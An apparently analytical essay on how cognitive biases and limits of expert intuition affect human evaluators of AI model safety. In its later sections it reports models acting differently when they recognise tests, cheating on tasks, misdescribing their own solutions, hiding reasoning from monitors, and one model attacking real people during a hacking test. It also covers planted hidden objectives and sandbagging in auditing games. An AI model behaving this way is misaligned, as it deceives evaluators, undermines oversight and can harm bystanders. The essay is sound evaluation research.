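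On average, students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes, and those who had read only the defendant's guessed 9.5. Students who had read one side also gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had read both, about 10.4 votes wide compared with 11.1, so they were slightly more confident. They were no more accurate when they had read the defendant's side, and less accurate when they had read the plaintiff's, so they should have been less confident. The arguments contained no facts beyond the background everyone had, so students could have worked out roughly what the other side would say.

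Suppose an evaluator reads a developer's long, well-organised argument that its model is safe, and nobody has written an equally long argument that it is dangerous. Even knowing this, the evaluator might end up more confident than a colleague would be after reading both.

### Finding agreement

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. *Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (Wason, 1960) describes the classic experiment on seeking evidence. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set he told them whether it fitted. Someone who suspected "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and would hear that both fitted. But the rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so sets that go up by two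 could never reveal the mistake. Trying 1, 2, 5 would have revealed it at once, because that set also fits the rule. Only six people found the rule without first announcing a wrong one, and nine announced at least two wrong ones.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that trying cases one expects to fit is often a sensible way to test an idea. It fails in Wason's task because the real rule is so much broader than most people's guess. An evaluator usually can't know in advance whether the method will fail for them too. Suppose an evaluator believes a model refuses dangerous requests, and tries twenty blunt ones. The model refuses them all, but it would do the same if it were only reacting to alarming words. To tell the difference, the evaluator would have to put a dangerous request in innocent words, or a harmless one in alarming words.

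People also distort evidence they didn't choose. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes experiments by Carlson and Russo in which 126 students read the papers of a mock civil case and another 122 read those of a criminal one. All of them first watched a video, made for real jurors, that warned against hasty opinions. As they read, they noted which side each piece of evidence supported and which verdict they were leaning towards. They tended to interpret new evidence as favouring the side they already preferred. An ambiguous document then looks like further support, and the case seems more coherent to the reader than the documents justify.

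The halo effect has a similar influence on how people judge one person's separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after studying army officers' ratings of their men. The ratings for different qualities were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. In one set, ratings of physique and intelligence had a correlation of 0.31. He concluded that officers formed a general opinion of a man and let it influence every rating.

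Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) tested the effect by showing 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke with a foreign accent and was warm in one film and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. The students didn't think how much they liked him had influenced these ratings. Some even thought his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

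In a made-up example, an evaluator is impressed by how well a model writes code and then gives it a generous mark for honesty. A reader of the report would see two good marks and might think the evaluator had reached them independently.

### What comes easily

Kahneman thought that people automatically register how easily they perceive or remember something. Psychologists call this ease fluency, and it affects what people believe. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how likely various statements were to be true, on a scale from one to seven, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of statements that appeared only once stayed about the same. Psychologists call this increase with repetition the illusory truth effect.

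Knowledge is only partial protection. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who had shown elsewhere that they knew the right answer. Ease of reading can have a similar effect. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) found that people were slightly more likely to believe a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" if its colour stood out well from the background. (This is a different claim from the discredited one that faint print makes people reason better.)

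Suppose one test finds no sign of deception in a model. The result goes into a summary, a slide and two emails. By the time an evaluator hears it in a meeting, it may feel well established, though it still rests on one test.

Anchoring happens when a number that comes to mind first shifts a later estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Kahneman did not count this as attribute substitution, because people are still answering the right question. The wheel just makes some answers come to mind more easily than others.

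Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring also helps explain why people are too sure of their estimates. When asked for a range, people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. For example, an evaluator who hears a colleague guess that a model misbehaves "about 1% of the time" might settle on a range of 0.5% to 2% when the evidence is also consistent with 10%.

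### Evidence that repeats itself

The illusion of validity can do harm because pieces of evidence that agree sometimes predict less well than pieces that don't, as Kahneman and Tversky showed. They asked people to predict students' average grades from pairs of aptitude tests, and told them that every test was equally good at predicting success. The tests in one pair were highly correlated, and those in the other were uncorrelated. People were more confident when they used the correlated pair, whose scores usually agreed. The difference was far too large to be chance (t = 4.80, with 129 degrees of freedom). But the uncorrelated pair allows better predictions, because a test that largely repeats another adds little information.

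The size of the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.4 with grades, and the two tests have a correlation of r with each other. The best combination of the two then has a correlation with grades of

0.4 × √(2/(1 + r)).

If the tests are uncorrelated, this is 0.57. If r is 0.8, it is 0.42, which is hardly better than using one test.

The fraction under the root is the number of independent tests that the pair is worth. For n observations, where every pair has the same correlation r, the general formula is

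effective sample size = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If every pair of observations has correlation r, the average of n observations is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. This number is the effective sample size. If an evaluator reads 20 transcripts and r is 0.5, it is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Reading more transcripts of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. The evaluator would gain much more by choosing varied transcripts. If the 20 came from four unrelated settings, with five from each and the same correlation within a setting, the effective sample size would be about 6.7.

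The 0.5 is an assumption for this example. The real figure depends on what the evaluator is measuring and how the transcripts were produced. If r were 0.05, the same 20 transcripts would be worth about 10. But transcripts may resemble each other for obvious reasons, such as one person having written all the prompts or the model having recognised all of them as tests. An evaluator who reads 20 such transcripts and finds good behaviour in each will probably feel the case getting stronger with each one.

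Having more information can also make people more confident. *Additional information* describes a 1973 experiment in which Paul Slovic had horse-race handicappers make predictions using five facts they had chosen about a race, then 10, 20 and 40. They became much more confident with more facts, but their accuracy barely changed.

### Trust in small samples

Training in statistics does not always prevent such mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), surveyed researchers at two psychology meetings. In one question, they described an experiment on 20 people that had found a statistically significant result, and asked how likely a repeat with 10 people was to be significant too. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave an answer between 40% and 60%. According to Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions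 for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the participants included two people who had written statistics textbooks.

Another question was about a student who had found a surprising result in 40 animals. Most respondents recommended a repeat, typically with 20 animals, which would give the student only slightly better than even odds of another significant result. Tversky and Kahneman then asked what the student should do if the repeat showed a weaker effect in the same direction that wasn't significant. The most common answer was to look for an explanation of the difference, although chance could easily have produced it. They thought this habit explains why experience doesn't correct the error, since researchers who can explain every odd result never notice how much results vary by chance.

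The paper is famous, but Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"*, calls it "shockingly sparse" on its methods and sample, and knew of no attempt to replicate it. Trained people can also take sample size into account. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026), people with doctorates gave an average confidence rating of 69.85 to findings from large samples and 43.09 to findings from small ones. However, each of them saw both kinds, which makes size hard to overlook, much as the traders valued the sports cards more sensibly when they saw both sets. An evaluator usually has only one set of tests, so its size may be easier to overlook.

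Tversky and Kahneman's remedy was to calculate instead of guessing. Suppose a model passes 50 independent tests without a failure. If its real failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁵⁰. For a failure rate of 5.8%, the chance is 5%. The tests therefore rule out failure rates above about 6% at 95% confidence, but nothing lower. (A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of tests.)

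Many people would probably find 50 passes out of 50 reassuring. But a model with a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would pass all 50 tests 99.5% of the time, so a perfect score is almost no evidence against such a fault. If people used the model a million times a day, the fault would occur about a hundred times a day. Ruling out a fault that common with 95% confidence would take roughly 30,000 independent tests without a failure, and more if the tests resembled each other.

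This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Evaluators usually pick harder cases, so 50 passes may be stronger evidence of safety than it suggests. But someone has to judge how much harder the tests were than real use, and that judgement may also rest on a quick impression.

### Are these really errors?

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that Kahneman and Tversky made people look worse than they are, partly because simple rules of thumb are often accurate. He and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62% of the Americans and all of the Germans answered correctly. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and picked it for that reason, which works because people tend to hear more about big cities. With Jean Czerlinski, they also compared multiple regression,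 which weighs all the clues, with a rule that uses only the best clue available. Across 20 prediction problems, the simple rule was right about 71% of the time on new cases, and regression about 68%.

Kahneman wrote in *A perspective on judgment and choice* (2003) that studying biases is compatible with thinking that intuition is generally skilled and successful. A rule that usually works can still fail badly in some cases, and "polite models are safe" would be a poor rule if nearly all models are polite.

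The other part, which is more damaging if it is right, is Gigerenzer's argument that the tests themselves produce some of the biases. His favourite example was Linda, another of Kahneman and Tversky's characters, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. In one study 89% of people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". That can't be correct, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer replied that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible", and that far fewer people make the mistake when they are asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description.

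Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had discovered the effect of such wording themselves. In their 1983 experiment on heart attacks, the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when they asked about numbers of people instead of percentages. In his lecture, Kahneman says the illusions disappear when a rule against the intuition comes to mind in time for people to overrule it, and some wordings bring that rule to mind. He also thought it very unlikely that educated people took "probable" to mean "similar", and complained that his critics had ignored the near-perfect correlations in experiments like the one on Tom W.

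Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, one of the critics, later ran experiments together with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, but did not fully settle the matter. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with 1,032 people. The results for Linda supported Kahneman, but the question about a second character, James, did not produce the error. So the effect is real, but it depends on the details of the question.

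In 1967 a review of more than 160 experiments concluded that people are fairly good intuitive statisticians, but by 1974 Tversky and Kahneman were arguing the opposite. Lejarraga and Hertwig point to a broader change in method. Many of the older experiments let people learn from repeated trials, whereas the newer ones tended to give them a written description and ask for a single judgement, a difference Kahneman and Tversky had noted in 1973. People may well be good at the first kind of task and bad at the second. An evaluator who reads about a model and gives a verdict, with little feedback, is usually closer to the second.

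Gigerenzer made the same kind of objection to research on overconfidence. With Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting (1991), he gave people a typical set of general-knowledge questions. They were about 67% confident on average but right only 53% of the time. When the questions compared randomly chosen German cities by size, the same people were about 71% confident and right 72% of the time. Gigerenzer and his colleagues concluded that people know roughly how reliable their clues are, and that researchers had made them look overconfident by choosing too many questions on which the usual clues mislead.

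Choosing questions at random doesn't always remove overconfidence. Dale Griffin and Tversky (1992) asked people to compare randomly chosen American states, and found clear overconfidence on a hard subject, high-school graduation rates. People were right about half the time, no better than chance, but were about 66% confident. Gigerenzer's result is reassuring for people who have reliable clues and meet ordinary cases. But safety evaluators deliberately look for unusual cases, and their usual clues would mislead them about a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test.

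## When an expert's quick judgement deserves trust

For much of their careers, Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying fire commanders, encouraged organisations to rely on expert intuition, while Kahneman ran experiments in which intuition failed. They worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, and subtitled the resulting paper "A Failure to Disagree". They concluded that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. It is safer to look at what the expert is judging and what chance they have had to learn about it.

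### Intuition as recognition

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders make good decisions at a fire, where there is no time to compare options. Commanders usually thought of only one plan, though the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two. The commanders imagined carrying out the plan, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and moved on to another only if they couldn't fix the first. This worked because they had more than a decade of experience to draw on and could notice, for example, signs that a house was about to collapse. They used both systems, since the plan came to mind automatically (System 1) and they then checked it deliberately (System 2).

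Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed nurses who looked after newborn babies in intensive care. They could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. By asking about particular incidents, the researchers identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis for a training programme. Interviews like these are better at revealing which signs nurses use than at showing how often the nurses are right, because people probably remember best the babies they were right about.

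Kahneman and Klein adopt a definition from the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, who called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings back something from memory, and that memory supplies the answer. A nurse recognises a sick baby much as a child recognises a dog.

Recognition works only for patterns a person has seen before. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment in which Chase and Simon briefly showed chess players a board and then asked them to recall it. Masters remembered more than novices when the position could have come from a real game, but did no better when the pieces were placed randomly.

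### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

The first condition for skilled intuition is a high-validity environment, where things people can observe are reliably related to what they want to know. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. But if public information showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Kahneman and Klein therefore see more reason to trust a fire commander about a building than a trader about a stock. An environment can be uncertain and still have high validity. In poker, for example, some bets are reliably better than others, even though good players often lose a hand.

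The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding may fail this condition even if there are signs of danger, because they have never seen such a fire. Larrick and Feiler add that practice has to stay difficult, because a doctor who sees thousands of elementary cases stops improving.

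James Shanteau's 1992 review of professions fits this account fairly well. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Of these professions, intelligence analysis is probably the most similar to judging whether a model is safe. In both, people have partial evidence about a subject that may be hiding something, and they may wait years to find out whether they were right.

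Some environments are worse than unpredictable because their feedback teaches people wrong intuitions. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called these environments wicked. One of his examples is a physician in the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of them then developed typhoid because he had infected them. Each case must have strengthened his trust in his hunches.

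Safety evaluation could be a wicked environment too, although evaluators cause the good behaviour they expect less directly. Suppose an evaluator has a hunch that a model is well behaved and tests it. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, the hunch seems right. After release, any failure that nobody notices looks like another success. If the evaluator blocks the release instead, nobody learns whether the model would have been fine.

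### Skilled at one task and not at the next

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some tasks but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail.

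Kahneman thought this helps to explain the illusion of validity. Finance professionals get plenty of feedback on some short-term judgements, so they have good reason to be confident about those. But they feel just as confident about long-term judgements, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. An evaluator who is very good at getting past a model's safeguards could make the same mistake when asked whether the model would deceive its developer. The two tasks require different skills, which would be easy to miss because they involve the same model and perhaps the same transcripts.

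The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to this. Engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to judge matters outside their competence, and know who could answer better. Kahneman and Klein suggest that they learn where their expertise ends from standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. An evaluator has less of all three. There may also be no better expert to refer people to, and somebody has to decide whether to release the model.

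Experts seem able to notice when something doesn't fit. Some physicians sense that a case belongs to no familiar category and that they need to search deliberately for the diagnosis. Kahneman and Klein contrast this with judging whether one's own intuition is correct, which even experts do badly. An anomaly is outside the expert and violates a pattern they have learned. This might be why OpenAI's testers were right to feel that the new GPT-4o was slightly off, since they had talked to many versions of the model and knew what was normal. A feeling that everything is normal is less useful, because a dangerous model might also seem normal.

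### How much a good result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives an exact meaning to "valid cue". It says how far a piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim:

P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(pass).

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, and that safe models pass a certain test 99% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 800 would be safe, and 792 of those would pass. If unsafe models pass 90% of the time, 180 of the 200 unsafe ones would pass too. A model that passed would then have a 180/972, or 18.5%, chance of being unsafe, barely below the original 20%. If unsafe models pass only 10% of the time, 20 would pass, and the chance falls to 20/812, or about 2.5%.

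| Share of unsafe models that pass | Chance a model is unsafe after a pass | Chance it is unsafe after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.5% | 71% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 96% |

A pass looks the same for a safe model as for an unsafe one, and the transcript may be equally reassuring. Whether a pass is a valid cue depends on how often unsafe models pass, which the evaluator can't learn by looking at a model that passed. To find out, someone would have to give the test to models already known to be unsafe.

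The last column shows that the weaker test is still useful when a model fails it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a real failure that would have been tempting to dismiss. During a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

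Repeating the weak test helps only if the results are independent. Ten independent passes would lower the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 9%. But if 90% of unsafe models always pass, perhaps because they detect the test, and the rest always fail, the evaluator learns almost nothing from further passes.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can turn a good test into a poor one. In an invented example, an unsafe model passes 10% of the time when it mistakes the test for real use and 99% of the time when it recognises the test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it passes about 90% overall. The evaluator thinks they are using the stronger test in the table, but they are using the weaker one.

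AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese press article on this work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also says that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching.

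A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behaviour more directly. As cheema explains, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it had made. Mythos 5.2 got such a score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These scores don't show whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

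A small experiment on Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the same model, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it did so in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. But if the result holds more widely, a recognisable test could understate the model's cheating about fivefold.

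Four days earlier, peralice had published a post arguing that models often don't stop cheating even when they are obviously being tested. An evaluator who had correctly learned this from many earlier models would have been misled about the next one.

OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the stated purpose was wrong. This may be compatible with the result for Fable 5.2, since peralice's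 extra line also described what the benchmark measured.

Test results can make a model look better or worse than it is. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to tell evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. This evidence does not show that most good results are fake.

### Does the argument work?

Kahneman and Klein argue that skilled intuition requires valid cues and the opportunity to learn them. Judgements about a model's rare or future behaviour meet neither condition, which suggests that an evaluator's confidence in them is not evidence that they are right.

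The first premise is well supported, though mostly by comparisons between professions, which differ in many other ways. It would be hard to randomly assign people to spend ten years fighting fires or picking stocks. How researchers identify experts is also a problem. Klein's field usually relies on the opinion of colleagues, but Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently without predicting anything. They count people as experts only if their superior performance can be reproduced. The premise still seems right to me about reliable skill, because it is hard to see how anyone could learn to recognise a pattern that doesn't exist or that they never encounter.

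Intuition can have some value even when the conditions are missing, because validity comes in degrees. The Israeli officer selectors' forecasts were better than chance, but the selectors were much too sure of them. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee skill. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed but still gave too much weight to appearance.

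The second premise is too strong, because there probably are valid cues to some rare behaviour. A model that lies about small things in testing may be more likely to lie about large ones, and its internal activity may reveal something that its answers don't. But nobody has seen enough confirmed cases of catastrophic misbehaviour to learn which cues matter. Even if someone had, a new model could behave differently from the ones they learned on, as Fable 5.2 did. For verdicts on rare or future behaviour, the second condition clearly fails, though it is uncertain how far the first does. The argument still holds, because skill requires both conditions.

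Evaluators' confident verdicts might be right more often than their hesitant ones, even if the evaluators have little skill. Kahneman and Klein call confidence unreliable, which is a weaker claim than calling it uninformative. In Larrick and Feiler's summary of the research, people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. But nobody has a record that would show whether confident verdicts on a model's rare or future behaviour are right more often than hesitant ones. Until someone does, the reasonable policy is to give an evaluator's confidence no weight but still consider the evidence and reasons behind the verdict, since these may be good and the verdict may well be correct.

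### Where evaluators do get feedback

Much of an evaluator's work gives quick feedback, which makes it more like nursing than stock picking. If a model writes faulty code, the evaluator can run it and see it fail within seconds. If a model answers a request it should have refused, the evaluator can read the answer. People who do this hundreds of times should develop real skill, and their quick judgements on such tasks probably deserve a good deal of trust.

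However, feedback helps only if the evaluator looks at it. When peralice first ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of tasks, it appeared to cheat on almost none. An automated grader had flagged some attempts as cheating, but peralice skimmed them, read what the model said about its work, and suspected that the grader had bugs. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. The cue was valid and available, but an experienced person's first impression was still wrong, partly because it came from the model's own account.

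Making skilled evaluators spell everything out can worsen their judgements. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Trainees did better if they first read a list of the visible features, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse, presumably because the list drew their attention to details they would otherwise have rightly ignored. An evaluation team that required the same checklist for every judgement might improve the novices' verdicts and worsen some of the experts'.

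### Searching for planted faults

If there isn't enough feedback about hidden faults, researchers can create more by planting a fault and asking people to find it. They call this an auditing game. The best-known one is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic.

Marks and colleagues first trained a model on documents about invented errors in reward models, which are programs that score another model's answers during training. One such error was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the errors, and found that it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. It had acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly rate highly.

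Four teams who knew nothing about this objective or the training then investigated the model. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and they found the objective using methods such as searching the data, examining the model's internal activity and trying to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective. METR's access to Claude Mythos 5.2 was fairly close to the fourth team's, although METR was not looking for a secret objective.

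If auditors found three-quarters of hidden objectives and never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would lower the chance that a model has one from 20% to about 6%. But four teams searching one model can't establish that detection rate. The three successes are also better evidence of what people can find with time and good tools than of how reliable their first impressions are.

Later games have been less encouraging. AISI published one in December 2025 that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which were sandbagging, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't reveal when asked. An AI agent searched for these behaviours and found them more easily when the researchers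 had planted them through documents, as in the earlier 2025 game, than when they had used examples of the behaviour itself.

That last result suggests that skill at finding planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. If success depends so much on how someone planted the fault, it may depend even more on whether anyone planted it. A planted objective leaves traces, such as many documents about reward models, that a natural one might not. Players also know there is probably something to find, so they keep looking, whereas the auditor of an ordinary model has to decide when to stop. And expertise transfers poorly even between neighbouring tasks, so people who practise on planted faults could become expert mainly at auditing games.

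I still expect some of the skill to carry over, because both tasks involve noticing odd behaviour and looking for its cause. Researchers could check this more directly by using natural faults that have already been discovered. For example, they could give auditors the sycophantic GPT-4o and the version it replaced, without saying which is which, and count how many identify the faulty version and can say what is wrong with it. The auditors would need to be unaware of the episode, and such people are becoming hard to find.

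## Wishful thinking, deference to machines and automatic alarm

An evaluator who has accepted a first impression can slow down and check it. Checking may not be enough if the evaluator badly wants the model to be safe, because it may only produce better excuses for believing that it is. Checking a first impression also misses the problem if the evaluator took the verdict from an automated grader and never formed an impression. And sometimes the first impression is that the model is dangerous, so checking may make the evaluator less worried.

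### Reasoning towards a wish

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the reasoner wants, and it can involve careful thought. Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (2002) gave people a version of Wason's card problem, in which most people fail to pick the cards that could prove a rule wrong. About half picked the right cards when the rule implied that they might die young, compared with fewer than one in five when they had no reason to fear the rule. People looked for a flaw in the rule when they wanted it to be wrong. Similarly, an evaluator might search for bugs in a test whose result would delay a launch, but not in one the model passed.

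If people can use reasoning to support what they wish were true, those who reason better might be more biased, and the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) reported this result. They showed Americans a table of invented figures on gun control and crime. In a similar table from Yu and Opfer (2024), *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Gun control did better in this example, because crime rose in 75% of the cities that had it and 84% of those that didn't. But it looks worse at first, because 223 is much more than 107.

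Kahan's team varied which answer was correct. People who were good with numbers did better than others when the correct answer suited their politics, but no better when it didn't, so the most numerate people were the most polarised.

This finding became famous but has replicated poorly. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one independent replication, in Australia, against six failures and three mixed results. The original authors had objected that some failures came from unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and his co-authors tested 2,355 people on five political topics, using a national panel that one of the original authors had accepted as representative enough. More numerate people did better by almost the same amount whether or not the answer suited their side. On gun control, political bias was about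 19 percentage points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

The wider evidence is more mixed. According to *Pro-Science Beliefs* (2025), disagreement between liberals and conservatives about climate change and evolution is greatest among the most reflective people on each side, though motivated reasoning may not be the reason. *From political to democratic sophistication* (2025) cites research showing that politically sophisticated people are especially prone to motivated reasoning. But in *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024), better reasoners were better at spotting fallacies in arguments on both sides, and their advantage was greatest with fallacies that supported their own views. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) was inconclusive on whether numeracy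 affects the direction of people's bias.

Greater ability probably doesn't make people more biased, but it doesn't make them impartial either. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, and numeracy did not change that gap. These studies mostly compare people of different ability, so they don't show what happens when the same evaluator thinks for longer. More thought is still worth trying, but an evaluator who wants a certain answer also needs a colleague without that preference.

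### Do developers fool themselves?

People who have spent months building a model have reasons to want it to be safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that writing one is motivated reasoning. The writers may be trying to show that the system is safe when they should be finding out whether it is.

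This argument is plausible, but the paper has no data on how developers reason. It does put a 66% probability on the worry that evaluators may bias their tasks under pressure. But that figure is a forecast by 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing experts such as economists and futurists, so it is weak evidence about real evaluators.

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, cover many more biases. They suggest that developers may ignore signs that a project is unsafe, because people often avoid bad news. Developers may also overestimate their control over a model, especially when racing a competitor. Roy-Stang and Davies chose biases that seemed relevant to AI and proposed ways to test for them, but did not run the tests. Many of their predictions also point in opposite directions. For example, they say that repeated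 headlines about doom could make people too worried and repeated advertising could make them too relaxed. Both predictions are reasonable, but we can't tell from a list like this which error is more common in a particular company.

Two other biases might make developers too trusting. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Robert Bornstein (1989) reviewed 208 experiments and found the effect reliable. But these experiments typically used simple things such as shapes, words and photographs, and a later review by Matthew Montoya and colleagues (2017) found that liking eventually falls with further repetition. A developer who has used a model every day for months and has seen it fail in irritating ways is in a very different situation from the people in these experiments.

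The other is optimism bias. Neil Weinstein (1980) found that students thought they were less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes such as a heart attack. A developer might similarly think that accidents are more likely at other companies. However, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) showed that the usual way of measuring this bias can make unbiased people look optimistic, particularly about rare events. AI catastrophes would be rare, so a survey asking developers to compare themselves with their rivals could have the same flaw.

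A better test would be to give the same transcripts to people who helped build a model and to equally skilled people who didn't, then compare both groups' verdicts with faults found later. Without such data, it is reasonable to take precautions against bias among developers, but not to dismiss a developer's verdict because of who gave it.

### Leaving it to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The person may stop looking for such evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999, and Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail.

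Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a moving target aligned with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

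The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65%, although the correct information was on the same screen.

These students underestimated the aid. It was 94% reliable at announcing events, but they put the figure at about 81%. They may still have relied on it to watch for events in their place. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today (2000) lists other explanations that the researchers considered, including a wish to save effort and a tendency to treat computers as authorities.

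Similarly, when a false engine-fire message appeared in a simulator, virtually all of the professional pilots shut the engine down. Aviation Today reports that the same pilots said afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

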